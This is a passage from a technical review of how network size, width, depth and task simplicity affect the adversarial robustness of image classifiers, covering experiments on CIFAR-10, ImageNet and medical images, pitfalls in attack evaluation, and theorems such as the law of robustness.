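Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless advise medical practitioners who lack the expertise or resources to defend a network to compare candidates on clean images and choose the least complex of those that perform equally well. This advice may not carry over to defended networks, because the dermoscopy benchmark *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* found networks designed for mobile devices exceptionally difficult to defend. Even for undefended networks, the choice depends on how the practitioner measures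 complexity. For chest X-rays, a practitioner who counted layers would choose CBR-LargeT, which had 88.37% accuracy under PGD at ε = 1, while one who counted weights would choose a ResNet, and even the best ResNet had 15.07%.

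## Attack experiments on networks of different sizes

The five-layer network that did so well on X-rays differed from the ResNets in filter size, pooling and skip connections as well as depth, so its lead is weak evidence about the effect of size. A better test changes only the width or depth of a single design. In such tests, larger networks usually keep more of their accuracy under attack if they were adversarially trained, though there are exceptions. Results for networks with standard training conflict.

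### Standard training

Mądry and colleagues made one of the early comparisons in 2017. Their smallest digit classifier had convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a fully connected layer of 64 units, and they built larger versions by repeatedly doubling all three numbers. For CIFAR-10, they compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide. When trained only on unaltered images, the larger networks classified clean images more accurately and resisted FGSM better, most clearly when the perturbation budget was small.

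Size did not protect the network at the full MNIST perturbation budget, though. A digit network with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units scored 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM. Mądry and colleagues also report a benefit from size only for one-step attacks. That benefit could mean that the decision boundary had moved away from the images, or that a single step had become worse at finding it.

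In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) trained fully connected networks with 128 to 2,048 units per layer and convolutional networks with widths of 128 to 1,024 on CIFAR-10, until each classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. For each image, they enlarged an adversarial perturbation step by step until the label changed, and took its length at that point as the distance to the decision boundary. The average distance rose with width in both kinds of network, and eventually levelled off in the fully connected ones.

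The chain from size to vulnerability predicts the opposite. The evidence is limited, though, because the fully connected networks classified only about half of the test images correctly, and the average includes images that a network misclassified. An attack can also overestimate the distance to the boundary if it misses the nearest part.

Rodriguez and colleagues' tests suggest the opposite, at least on two-class CIFAR-10, where accuracy under PGD fell steadily as the networks became deeper. Both results could be right. von Berg and colleagues varied width and measured Euclidean distance, while Rodriguez and colleagues varied depth and limited how much each pixel could change. If a network's gradient is spread over more pixels, its boundary can be farther away in Euclidean distance but closer for an attacker who changes every pixel a little.

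Much larger networks also resist visible changes better. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 pretrained image classifiers. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that an attack turns into errors. On average, this rate was 13.4 points lower for every tenfold increase in the number of weights and 3.2 points lower for every tenfold increase in training images. But the attacks used coloured masks, inserted objects, blur and artistic renderings. They did not limit the size of the change or use the networks' weights, so a network that tolerates them may still fail against a tiny, calculated perturbation. The larger networks also tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59), so the 13.4-point figure probably includes some of the effect of data.

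### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is harder for a network than standard training because the network has to classify every allowed version of an image correctly. The smallest digit networks of Mądry and colleagues could not do this. When trained against PGD, they predicted the same class for every image, although they were accurate after standard training. Larger networks had lower loss on PGD-perturbed images. This supports the view that a robust boundary takes more capacity, but a network with two filters in its first layer is far smaller than any in practical use, so its collapse is weak evidence for choosing between a medium network and a large one.

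Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, covered that range. They trained WideResNets, which are ResNets with extra filters in each layer, with 6 to 316 million weights. The training sets contained 5 to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. To the results they fitted the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

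where L is a loss that combines clean and attacked images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are positive constants, and B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images. With the data held fixed, a larger N lowers the loss, by less and less each time. The formula cannot represent a size beyond which more weights do harm, so its good fit is evidence that no strong effect of that kind occurred in the range tested. It does not rule out a small one.

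When the computation for training is fixed, a network can be too large, because a larger network needs more computation per image and so trains on fewer images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights using the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients, the smaller network scored 71.59% and the larger 70.69%. The smaller network did better because its computation was better divided between weights and data, so the result is not evidence that its decision boundary was simpler. Their best result, 73.71%, came from an even larger network, with 94 layers, trained on 500 million images.

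The same formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however large the networks become. Part of the reason is that the attacks make some test images invalid. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked images that defeated their best network and judged 727 of them invalid, because the attack had hidden the original object or produced a convincing picture of something else.

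Results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fit the same pattern but are harder to interpret. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four adversarially trained networks with their accuracies under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255:

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
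|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7 | 62.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8 | 60.1 |

Robust accuracy rises by 20 points from the smallest network to Swin-L. But the four networks have different designs, and ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule than the rest, so a comparison within one design is more informative. In the XCiT family, robust accuracy rises from 43.1% at 26.3 million weights to 49.6% at 103.8 million. Across families, robust accuracy does not consistently rise with size in Reznik and colleagues' figures.

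Robustness also depends on where the weights are in the network. *GRAPE* (2026), which proposes a way to add capacity gradually during adversarial training, cites earlier work in which adding weights did not always increase robustness, and shrinking the last stage of a network sometimes did.

### Width, correctness and stability

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied one exception to the advantage of larger networks in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* They trained 34-layer WideResNets on CIFAR-10 at widths 1, 5 and 10. The width-10 network has ten times as many filters per layer as the width-1 network, and so about a hundred times as many weights.

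An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies the clean image correctly and no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Clean accuracy measures how often the first condition holds. For the second, they introduced perturbation stability, the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under attack, whether or not it is correct. High stability alone does not make a network useful, since a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable.

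Adversarial training can give more or less weight to stability. Wu and colleagues write its objective as the average over the training images of

L(θ, x, y) + λ · max over allowed δ of [ L(θ, x + δ, y) − L(θ, x, y) ].

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second, weighted by λ, penalises any rise in the loss that a perturbation can cause. When λ = 1, the clean losses cancel and the formula becomes the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. A popular variant, TRADES, replaces the difference in the second term with a measure of how far the perturbation moves the network's output probabilities. The original TRADES paper recommended λ = 6.

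The table shows the results at these usual settings under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255. Wu and colleagues averaged each figure over three runs. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack.

| Training | Width | Clean accuracy (%) | Stability (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Correct answers that survive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
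| TRADES, λ = 6 | 1 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 | 62.7 |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 5 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 | 64.5 |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 10 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 | 63.8 |
| Adversarial training, λ = 1 | 1 | 77.30 | 66.48 | 47.99 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial training, λ = 1 | 5 | 85.82 | 62.23 | 50.87 | 59.3 |
| Adversarial training, λ = 1 | 10 | 85.62 | 61.62 | 50.12 | 58.5 |

Stability falls steadily as width increases under both methods, and Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbations. Robust accuracy still rises sharply from width 1 to width 5, because the wider network is right much more often. From width 5 to width 10, clean accuracy hardly changes and robust accuracy falls slightly.

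The fall in stability under TRADES is weaker evidence of fragility than it seems, because stability also counts wrong answers that stay the same under attack. The width-1 network misclassified 23.74% of the clean images, and its prediction was both wrong and stable on 21.52% of all images. About nine in ten of its wrong answers were therefore stable, compared with 63% of its correct ones. This would be expected of an attack that pushes images away from their true class, since that is unlikely to change an answer that is already wrong. The width-5 network made fewer mistakes and so had fewer of these stable errors, but its correct answers survived slightly more often than the width-1 network's. With ordinary adversarial training, however, wider networks were more fragile even when only correct answers are counted, as the share that survived fell with width from 62.1% to 58.5%.

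The small lead of width 5 over width 10 needs similar care. Under TRADES it is 0.27 points with a standard error of about 0.24, which three runs cannot distinguish from chance. Wu and colleagues also tried three other attacks on TRADES networks at λ = 6, and width 10 came out ahead in every case:

| Attack | Width 5: robust accuracy (%) | Width 10: robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.50 | 54.23 |
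| C&W, which uses differences between logits as its loss | 53.14 | 54.02 |
| FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change | 52.13 | 52.68 |
| Square, which uses no gradients | 56.79 | 57.64 |

The same reversal occurred on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. Under ordinary adversarial training, width 5 had a larger lead of 0.75 points (standard error about 0.25), but this was measured only with PGD.

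To explain the drop in stability, Wu and colleagues use the local Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is the greatest rate at which the loss can change near a given image. If this constant is at most K, a perturbation of size ε can raise the loss by at most ε·K. They prove that, for a fully connected ReLU network with H layers of m units each, the gradient of the loss near an image has a length of at most a constant times √(mH). Making the network ten times as wide raises this limit by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

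The theorem gives only an upper limit on the gradient, so the gradient itself may not grow when the limit does. The theorem also assumes that the first and last layers stay fixed and that the other weights remain very close to their random starting values, which may not be true of a practical WideResNet. Wu and colleagues therefore also recorded the largest gradient across the ten steps of each attack during TRADES training, and it was generally larger in wider networks. This supports their explanation, but a steeper loss does not necessarily mean that the decision boundary is closer, because the gap between the logits may also have grown.

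The proposed remedy is to raise λ as networks get wider. Under TRADES, the best robust accuracy was 48.01% for width 1 (at λ = 9), 55.61% for width 5 (at λ = 12) and 56.43% for width 10 (at λ = 18), so the widest network was the most robust once λ was tuned for each width. Ordinary adversarial training gave the same order, with best results of 49.24%, 54.36% and 55.78%. The width 10 result came at the highest λ tried, so a higher value might have done better.

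Trying many values of λ on a wide network takes a lot of processor time. Wu and colleagues' faster method, Width Adjusted Regularization, finds the best λ for a very narrow network and records the ratio between the two terms of the objective at the end of training. It then adjusts λ while a wider network trains to hold that ratio. For width 10, it arrived at λ = 16.43 and reached 56.46% in 50 hours of processor time, compared with 56.43% in 192 hours for the manual search. Under AutoAttack, the resulting network scored 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network of the same size.

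*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) reports a comparable tension between accuracy and stability in a small experiment on artificial data. The experiment increased the number of features relative to the number of training examples, which also gave its two-layer network more weights. The usual robust error rose, but a second measure, which counts only perturbations that leave the true class unchanged, fell because the network made fewer mistakes on clean data.

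### Simpler tasks with the same network

The word "simple" can also describe the task. In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) kept the network design fixed at ResNet-18 and varied the number of classes it had to learn. Suppose the networks are tested on whether a picture shows a dog. One network learns only the labels "dog" and "other", a second learns "dog", "cat" and "other", and so on up to all ten CIFAR-10 classes. To keep the comparison fair, Qian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed the prediction from dog to something else or from something else to dog. They repeated the experiment with 20 random orderings of the classes.

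After adversarial training, the networks that had learned fewer classes were more robust on the same question. Reducing the number of classes from ten to six made little difference, but reducing it to four or two made a large one. After standard training, by contrast, clean accuracy on the question rose slightly with the number of classes. Robustness can therefore change considerably without a change in network size, and comparing a two-class medical task with a ten-class photograph task mixes the effect of the task with that of the network.

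Qian and colleagues then combined ten two-class networks into one ten-class classifier, which chooses the class whose network gives the highest score. With ResNet-18 and ε = 8/255, the combination scored 44.4% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 43.2% for a single ten-class network. The gain was larger for a smaller convolutional network attacked with perturbations of limited Euclidean size, where the score rose from 47.4% to 55.4%. In each case the ten networks together had about ten times as many weights as the single network. Some of the gain may also come from the difficulty of the attack. Qian and colleagues found that the ten networks' gradients point in different directions, which makes it hard for a gradient-based attack to find one perturbation that works against the whole combination.

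### How a weak attack can reverse a ranking

An attack may fail because the decision boundary is far from the input or because the attack's search misses a boundary that is nearby. The second kind of failure is a serious problem when comparing networks of different sizes, since it can affect one network and not another. Extremely confident predictions are a common cause.

For two classes, the gradient of the usual loss is

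−(1 − p) · ∇F,

where F is the lead of the true class's logit and p is the probability that the network gives that class. As p approaches 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero. That alone does no harm to FGSM or PGD, which use only the signs. The trouble starts when 1 − p becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, because zero has no sign to follow.

The two-pixel classifier F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, which FGSM with ε = 1.8 defeated at the point (3, 2), shows the effect. At that point, F is 12 and 1 − p is about 0.000006, so the gradient of the loss is about (−0.000018, −0.000025). Both components are tiny, but their signs still give the attack the correct direction.

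Multiplying all three numbers in the classifier by 100 leaves the boundary and every label unchanged, but at (3, 2) F becomes 1,200 and 1 − p becomes about 10⁻⁵²¹. That is too small for 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic to store, so the computed gradient is zero and FGSM returns the image unchanged. PGD also stays at that point, however many steps it takes. A random start helps only if it lands close to the boundary, which in 32-bit arithmetic happens in fewer than 1 in 100 tries here. The classifier would therefore appear robust in the test, although the perturbation that caused the first version to misclassify the image also works on this one.

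Changing the attack's loss solves the problem. With the C&W loss, the attack lowers F directly. It uses the gradient of F, which is (300, 400), and moving both pixels down by 1.8 brings F to −60. Alternatively, the attack can divide the logits by their current gap before computing the usual loss. The scaled F is then 1, so 1 − p is 0.27 and the signs are correct again.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, show how large the error can be. They attacked a defended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of PGD. Its accuracy was 79.12% with the usual loss, 40.07% with the C&W loss and 40.15% with the usual loss on rescaled logits. AutoAttack reduced it to 39.77%. Rescaling alone removed nearly all the false robustness, so the size of the logits was almost certainly the cause.

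That error can reverse a comparison between a small network and a large one. Under PGD with the usual loss, the ResNet-18 appears 11 points more robust than a defended 70-layer WideResNet of width 16, which scored 67.96%. Under AutoAttack, the WideResNet scored 65.87% and led by 26 points. Errors of this size are rare among the networks Yu and colleagues tested. For 13 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of about 8/255 on each pixel, PGD with the usual loss came within 3.5 points of AutoAttack. But in Wu and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy at the usual settings of λ differs by less than a point between widths 5 and 10, so even an ordinary error could change which width appears more robust.

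One way to catch a failing attack is to run it with more than one loss and keep the lowest accuracy, but this is not always enough. In Yu and colleagues' tests of another network, a WideResNet defended with MMA training, PGD left at least 47% accuracy with every loss they tried, while AutoAttack left 39.76%.

An attack that doesn't use gradients, such as Square, gives a more independent check. Square changes patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. It has less information than PGD and should normally do less damage, so if it does more, PGD has failed. At λ = 6, PGD passed this test on all of Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. On CIFAR-100, every network was less accurate under Square than under PGD, by up to 2 points, so PGD had missed some successful perturbations.

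Transfer from another network works similarly. The attacker computes the perturbation on a second network, whose gradients are reliable, and applies it to the first. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, seven-step perturbations computed on an independently trained copy reduced accuracy to 64.2%, and a seven-step direct attack reduced it to 50.0%. The direct attack should be stronger, as it was here. If the transferred perturbations had reduced accuracy more, the direct attack would have been faulty.

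Finally, an attack with a very large perturbation budget should defeat any network. An attacker who may change every pixel by half the pixel range can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so accuracy must fall to chance. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on the 0–1 scale. No network can be that robust, so the attack must have been weak.

### Medical images

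In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) trained networks to detect malaria in a set of 27,558 blood-cell images. They compared MobileNetV3, a compact network designed for phones, with Swin-Tiny, which has 29 million weights and which they compressed by storing its numbers as 8-bit integers. Both networks withstood one-step attacks but fell to 0.00% accuracy under PGD. Being compact did not protect MobileNetV3, but the PGD test cannot rank the two networks because both scored zero. A smaller perturbation budget might have separated them. Swin-Tiny kept 81.00% accuracy against perturbations made for another network, but a hospital relying on that figure would greatly overestimate its protection against an attacker who knew the weights.

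Training can greatly affect the vulnerability of a network of a given size. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, trained ResNet-50 on nearly 200,000 chest X-rays. Small perturbations drastically reduced its performance after standard training, but only slightly after adversarial training. Adversarial training clearly reduced performance on clean images when the networks were trained on smaller sets of knee and lung scans, but only slightly on the large X-ray set. A comparison of networks adversarially trained on a few thousand images, like the one by Rodriguez and colleagues, may therefore partly reflect how well each network learns from limited data.

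Extreme confidence probably does not explain the five-layer network's 88% on X-rays. Rodriguez and colleagues' attack lowered the loss of the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. With two classes, that loss is log(1 + e^F), and its gradient is p·∇F, which stays large when p is close to 1. The gradient would be zero, however, if the software replaced very small probabilities with a fixed minimum before taking the logarithm. Running Square, or PGD with the C&W loss, on the same networks would determine whether extreme confidence is the explanation.

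## Mathematical results on size and robustness

A theorem applies to every network that meets its assumptions, whatever the attack, whereas an experiment covers only the networks trained for it and can mislead if the attack is weak. The main theorems on size and robustness give little support to the view that larger networks are inherently easier to fool, and the best known of them suggests the opposite. However, their assumptions do not closely match real images and trained networks.

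### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network needs many weights to fit noisy data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the greatest rate at which the network's output can change anywhere in the space of inputs. If a two-class network gives an image the score F = 1, the boundary at F = 0 is at least 1/L away, so a small L guarantees robustness. Under their law, a network with p weights that fits n noisy examples of dimension d has

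L ≥ about √(nd/p).

The law assumes that the labels contain noise, meaning variation that no function of the input can predict. It also assumes that the network fits the training labels more closely than the true function does, so it has memorised some of the noise. Finally, it assumes that the weights have bounded size, because otherwise a single weight with enough digits could index a huge list of functions.

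The most important assumption is isoperimetry, which means that any slowly changing function takes nearly the same value on nearly all inputs. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that the output differs from its mean by t or more must be at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where d is the input dimension and c is a constant. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy this condition.

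The proof starts with one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L and n random d-dimensional inputs, each randomly labeled +1 or −1. By isoperimetry, the function can't equal +1 on a large share of inputs and −1 on another large share, so one of those two sets has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that the function fits all n labels is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with p weights can compute about exp(p) noticeably different functions. For any of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

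CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of d = 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million.

| Weights p | nd/p | Bound on L, √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 154 | 12.4 |
| 10 million | 15.4 | 3.9 |
| 50 million | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 154 million | 1 | 1 |

The law's inputs have a typical length of about 1, so with L = 12 the score could fall from 1 to 0 over a distance of one twelfth of an image's typical length.

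These figures show how the bound scales, but nobody has proved the specific values. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit but unoptimised constants. For 50,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure, that version applies only if the noise has a variance of at least 0.69, which for labels of ±1 means that at least 22% are wrong. CIFAR-10 cannot be that noisy, since networks score 95% on its test images. Even with that much noise, the guaranteed bound for a million weights would be only about 0.01.

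The right value of d is also unclear for photographs, which fill only a small part of the space of possible images. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller "effective dimension". They take this to be between 15 and 150 for MNIST, so the law would require roughly 1 to 10 million weights for the dataset's 60,000 images. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at about 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

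The prediction for ImageNet depends even more on the choice of dimension. "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion weights, which assumes an effective dimension in the thousands. But the paper also cites an estimate of about 40 for the dimension. Multiplying that by 14 million images gives only 560 million weights, a size that robustly trained networks had already reached.

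Without isoperimetry, the factor of d can disappear. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), Wu, Huang and Zhang proved a bound that scales as √(n/p) for any data within a bounded region. For CIFAR-10, that bound falls to 1 at only 50,000 weights.

### Why size is necessary but not sufficient

The law sets a minimum for L but no maximum. A larger network can compute the same function as a smaller one, so it can be just as steep. Whether it is depends on training, which the law does not cover.

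Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd numbers are enough to fit the training data smoothly. Their construction stores every training image and its label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and places a smooth bump of the right sign at each image. The resulting L does not grow with n or d. But on the evenly spread data they consider, a new point almost always lies outside every bump, where the function outputs zero and so cannot classify it.

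Some kinds of network stay steep at every size. Peter describes a result by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, networks in which training changes only the last layer and leaves the others at their random starting weights. By the measure Bombari and colleagues used, these models were not robust however many weights they had. A different simplified model, which approximates a network by a linear function of its weights, became robust at about nd weights.

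The law also does not show that a small network is vulnerable on most images. L is the highest rate at which the network's output changes anywhere, and a network could be steep in a few places but flat around nearly every image. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data even if its average squared gradient is exponentially small.

For deep networks, the general bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)), where D is the number of layers. A larger D lowers the bound, which would favour using weights for depth over width. But D has almost no effect if the layers' weight matrices are kept from amplifying their inputs too much, so the law gives little reason to prefer deep networks to wide ones.

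von Berg and colleagues proved a version for classifiers that uses the average distance to the decision boundary in place of L, since rescaling the scores changes L but not the boundary. For a classifier that fits noisy labels, the average Euclidean distance is at most about

√(p/(nd)),

apart from constants and a small term that depends on d. This limit rises with size. For CIFAR-10 it is 0.08 at one million weights and 1 at 154 million, on the same scale as before.

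Here p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers that the network can represent. A network with 8-bit weights has at most 256 settings per weight, so p is at most about 5.5 times the number of weights. For weights that vary continuously, the proof limits only the average size of the score divided by L. The true distance to the boundary is at least that large and may be much larger, so this version does not show that it is near.

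Isoperimetry also matters for how width affects boundary distance. Von Berg and colleagues trained networks on artificial Gaussian data and found that boundary distance rose less clearly with width when they increased the data's variance, which weakens its concentration.

### Networks with random weights

Other theorems concern untrained networks, whose weights are random. Small adversarial perturbations exist even in these networks, and a linear score w·x illustrates why. Suppose the input has length √d and each of the d weights is random with variance 1/d. The score is then typically about 1 in size, and its gradient w has length about 1. Changing the input by a length of about 1 in the right direction is therefore enough to bring the score to zero, and this change is only about 1/√d of the input's length.

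For a CIFAR-10 image, 1/√d is 1.8%. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph it is 0.26%, close to the 0.27% and 0.19% that DeepFool needed to fool CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. The agreement may be a coincidence, since those networks were trained.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that a perturbation of about this relative size also changes the sign of a random two-layer network's output. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to deeper networks. With probability at least 1 − δ, a perturbation exists whose length, relative to the input, is at most

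C · √(log(1/δ)/d).

The constant C grows exponentially with depth, so the guarantee weakens as layers are added. Width does not appear in the formula, but the result requires that no layer be extremely narrow compared with the widest. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes this restriction.

Making a network very deep can eliminate the perturbations. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random network may compute an almost constant function. Such a network is stable only because its output barely depends on its input.

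### The theorem for convolutional networks

The results above are for fully connected networks, while most image classifiers are convolutional and apply the same small filters at every position. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved a similar theorem for convolutional networks in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. For any fixed input whose values lie between −1 and 1, a single gradient step changes the sign of the output with probability at least 95% over the random weights, and the length of that step does not grow with the size of the image. If most of the N input values are not close to zero, the input has a length of about √N, so the step is about 1/√N of the input's length.

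The proof needs three facts about the network, each of which holds with high probability:

- The output at the input is at most a in size.
- The gradient there has length at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

Moving against the gradient then lowers the output at a rate of at least 2C/3 the whole way. Over a distance of 2a/C, the output falls by at least 4a/3. It started at a or less, so it becomes negative.

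The hardest fact to prove is that the gradient barely changes. Daniely and Mehalel split the input into wave patterns of different frequencies, which a convolution processes separately, and use this to show that no layer stretches its input by more than a constant factor. The gradient is also spread thinly over many values, so changes in individual units have little effect on it.

The theorem treats depth as fixed, and depth strongly affects its constants. Each extra layer multiplies the step length in the proof by at least √10, or about 3.2. With five layers the proof allows a step of about 1.5 million, whereas a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels has a length of at most 224. The theorem therefore describes what happens as images grow without limit and guarantees nothing at ordinary image sizes.

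The theorem's conditions on width also exclude ordinary images. In every layer, including the input, the number of channels (values per position) must exceed a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions, and a colour photograph has only three channels. The number of channels must also not grow too fast from one layer to the next. The activation function must be smooth, which rules out ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result to hold for it.

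An earlier theorem, from *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025), gives usable numbers for some networks with odd activation functions, whose output changes sign when their input does. Only the first layer has to be random, and the later layers can have any weights, width or depth. The network gives opposite signs to x and −x, so half the rotated versions of an input receive each sign. On a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point lies close to any set that covers half the sphere, so a point with the opposite sign is nearby.

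For a fully connected first layer and a 95% probability, Daniely's formula gives a perturbation of at most 20% of the input's length for d = 3,072 and 5% for d = 50,176. The proof does not show how to find the perturbation.

These results may not hold after training. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay as close to linear as random ones. Evidence that ReLU networks behave nonlinearly between an image and its attacked version suggests that many trained networks are less linear. Daniely cites proofs that adversarial examples also exist in trained two-layer networks, so networks can remain vulnerable after training.

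### Tasks in which a robust boundary must be more complex

Mądry and colleagues' argument that a robust boundary must bend around the squares of allowed perturbations has also led to theorems. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs tasks in which simple classifiers are accurate but never robust. In one task, each of n input values equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise.

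With n = 100,000, the sum of the values is typically about 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 316, so its sign is almost always right. But an attacker who can change each value by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier is vulnerable on this task. Rounding each value to +1 or −1 before adding them removes the perturbation, but it makes the classifier nonlinear.

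In his other task, one input value reveals the label, but a small perturbation can erase it. The remaining values determine the label only through a function that takes exponential time to compute. A robust classifier has to compute that function, while an ordinary one can just use the revealing value. These examples prove that robustness can require much more complexity, but he built them for that purpose, so they don't show that the same is true for photographs or X-rays.

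Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) argue in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that the problem does affect trained networks, because standard training favours boundaries that are too simple. They trained three ReLU networks to separate two classes of small blobs in a plane. One had two layers of 100 units (about 10,000 weights), one had four layers of 100 (about 30,000), and one had two layers of 1,000 (about one million).

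Sanyal and colleagues compared the three networks with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training example. A training example at distance D from the closest example of the other class is at least D/2 from this classifier's boundary. The boundaries of all three networks were much simpler and passed closer to some of the blobs. A hundredfold difference in the number of weights did not produce the winding boundary needed for robustness. The researchers judged this by eye, from data with only two dimensions.

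The nearest-neighbour classifier is large because it stores all n examples and their labels, which takes n(d + 1) numbers. Bubeck and Sellke's smooth function uses the same number, about 154 million for CIFAR-10.

One theorem on the subject uses blobs centred on points of a square grid. One class is at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, and the other is at (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on. The simpler boundary is the straight line halfway between these two diagonals, which separates the classes perfectly but passes 0.35 from every centre. A chequerboard that labels each unit square by the grid point at its middle has its boundary 0.5 from every centre.

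Sanyal and colleagues add that their family of chequerboard classifiers looks more complex than straight lines but is slightly simpler by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way.

If boundaries are too simple because the labels are too coarse, finer labels should help. Sanyal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, then added up the logits within each broader group of classes. This network made fewer errors under attack than a ResNet-50 trained directly on the broader groups. Qian and colleagues found that learning fewer classes made networks more robust, but they used adversarial training, while Sanyal and colleagues used standard training for this comparison.

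### Wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues also proved a result that suggests a possible disadvantage of larger networks. They assumed that the data lie in a limited number of small balls, each containing images of one true class, and that a fraction of the training labels are wrong. With enough training examples, every ball contains at least one wrong label. Any classifier that fits all the training labels must then make an error in every ball, and an attacker can move any image in the ball to the point where the error occurs. A network too small to fit the wrong labels could therefore be safer than a larger one that fits them.

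This is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, which allows a large network to fit noise smoothly. New inputs are far from the wrongly labelled examples when the data is evenly spread in many dimensions, but close to them in the small balls that Sanyal and colleagues consider. Real images could resemble either case.

Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. A network with standard training fitted every label, while an adversarially trained network failed to fit 997, of which 994 were random. The researchers take this as evidence that adversarial training avoids memorising noise. But about 8,100 of the 60,000 labels must have been wrong, so the adversarially trained network still fitted nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues also acknowledge that memorised noise accounts for only part of the vulnerability seen in practice.

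### What the theorems imply for the chain

None of these results supports the claim that larger networks have more complex decision boundaries. The three networks of Sanyal and colleagues are weak evidence against it. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random network is almost linear around a typical input, even when it is very wide. Its boundary there is therefore nearly flat.

The theorems provide more counterexamples to the inference that a more complex decision boundary lies closer to the images. Random networks have nearly flat boundaries very close to their inputs, and in the tasks studied by Nakkiran and by Sanyal and colleagues, the simpler boundary is less robust. The inference does hold when the extra complexity comes from fitting mislabeled examples in the middle of a class.

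For networks that fit noisy data, the law of robustness counts against the overall claim that larger networks are less robust. The version by von Berg and colleagues does so most directly, because its upper limit on boundary distance rises with size. But a larger network may not reach that higher limit, and an average Euclidean distance does not determine robust accuracy.

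## Maps made by projecting the network's features

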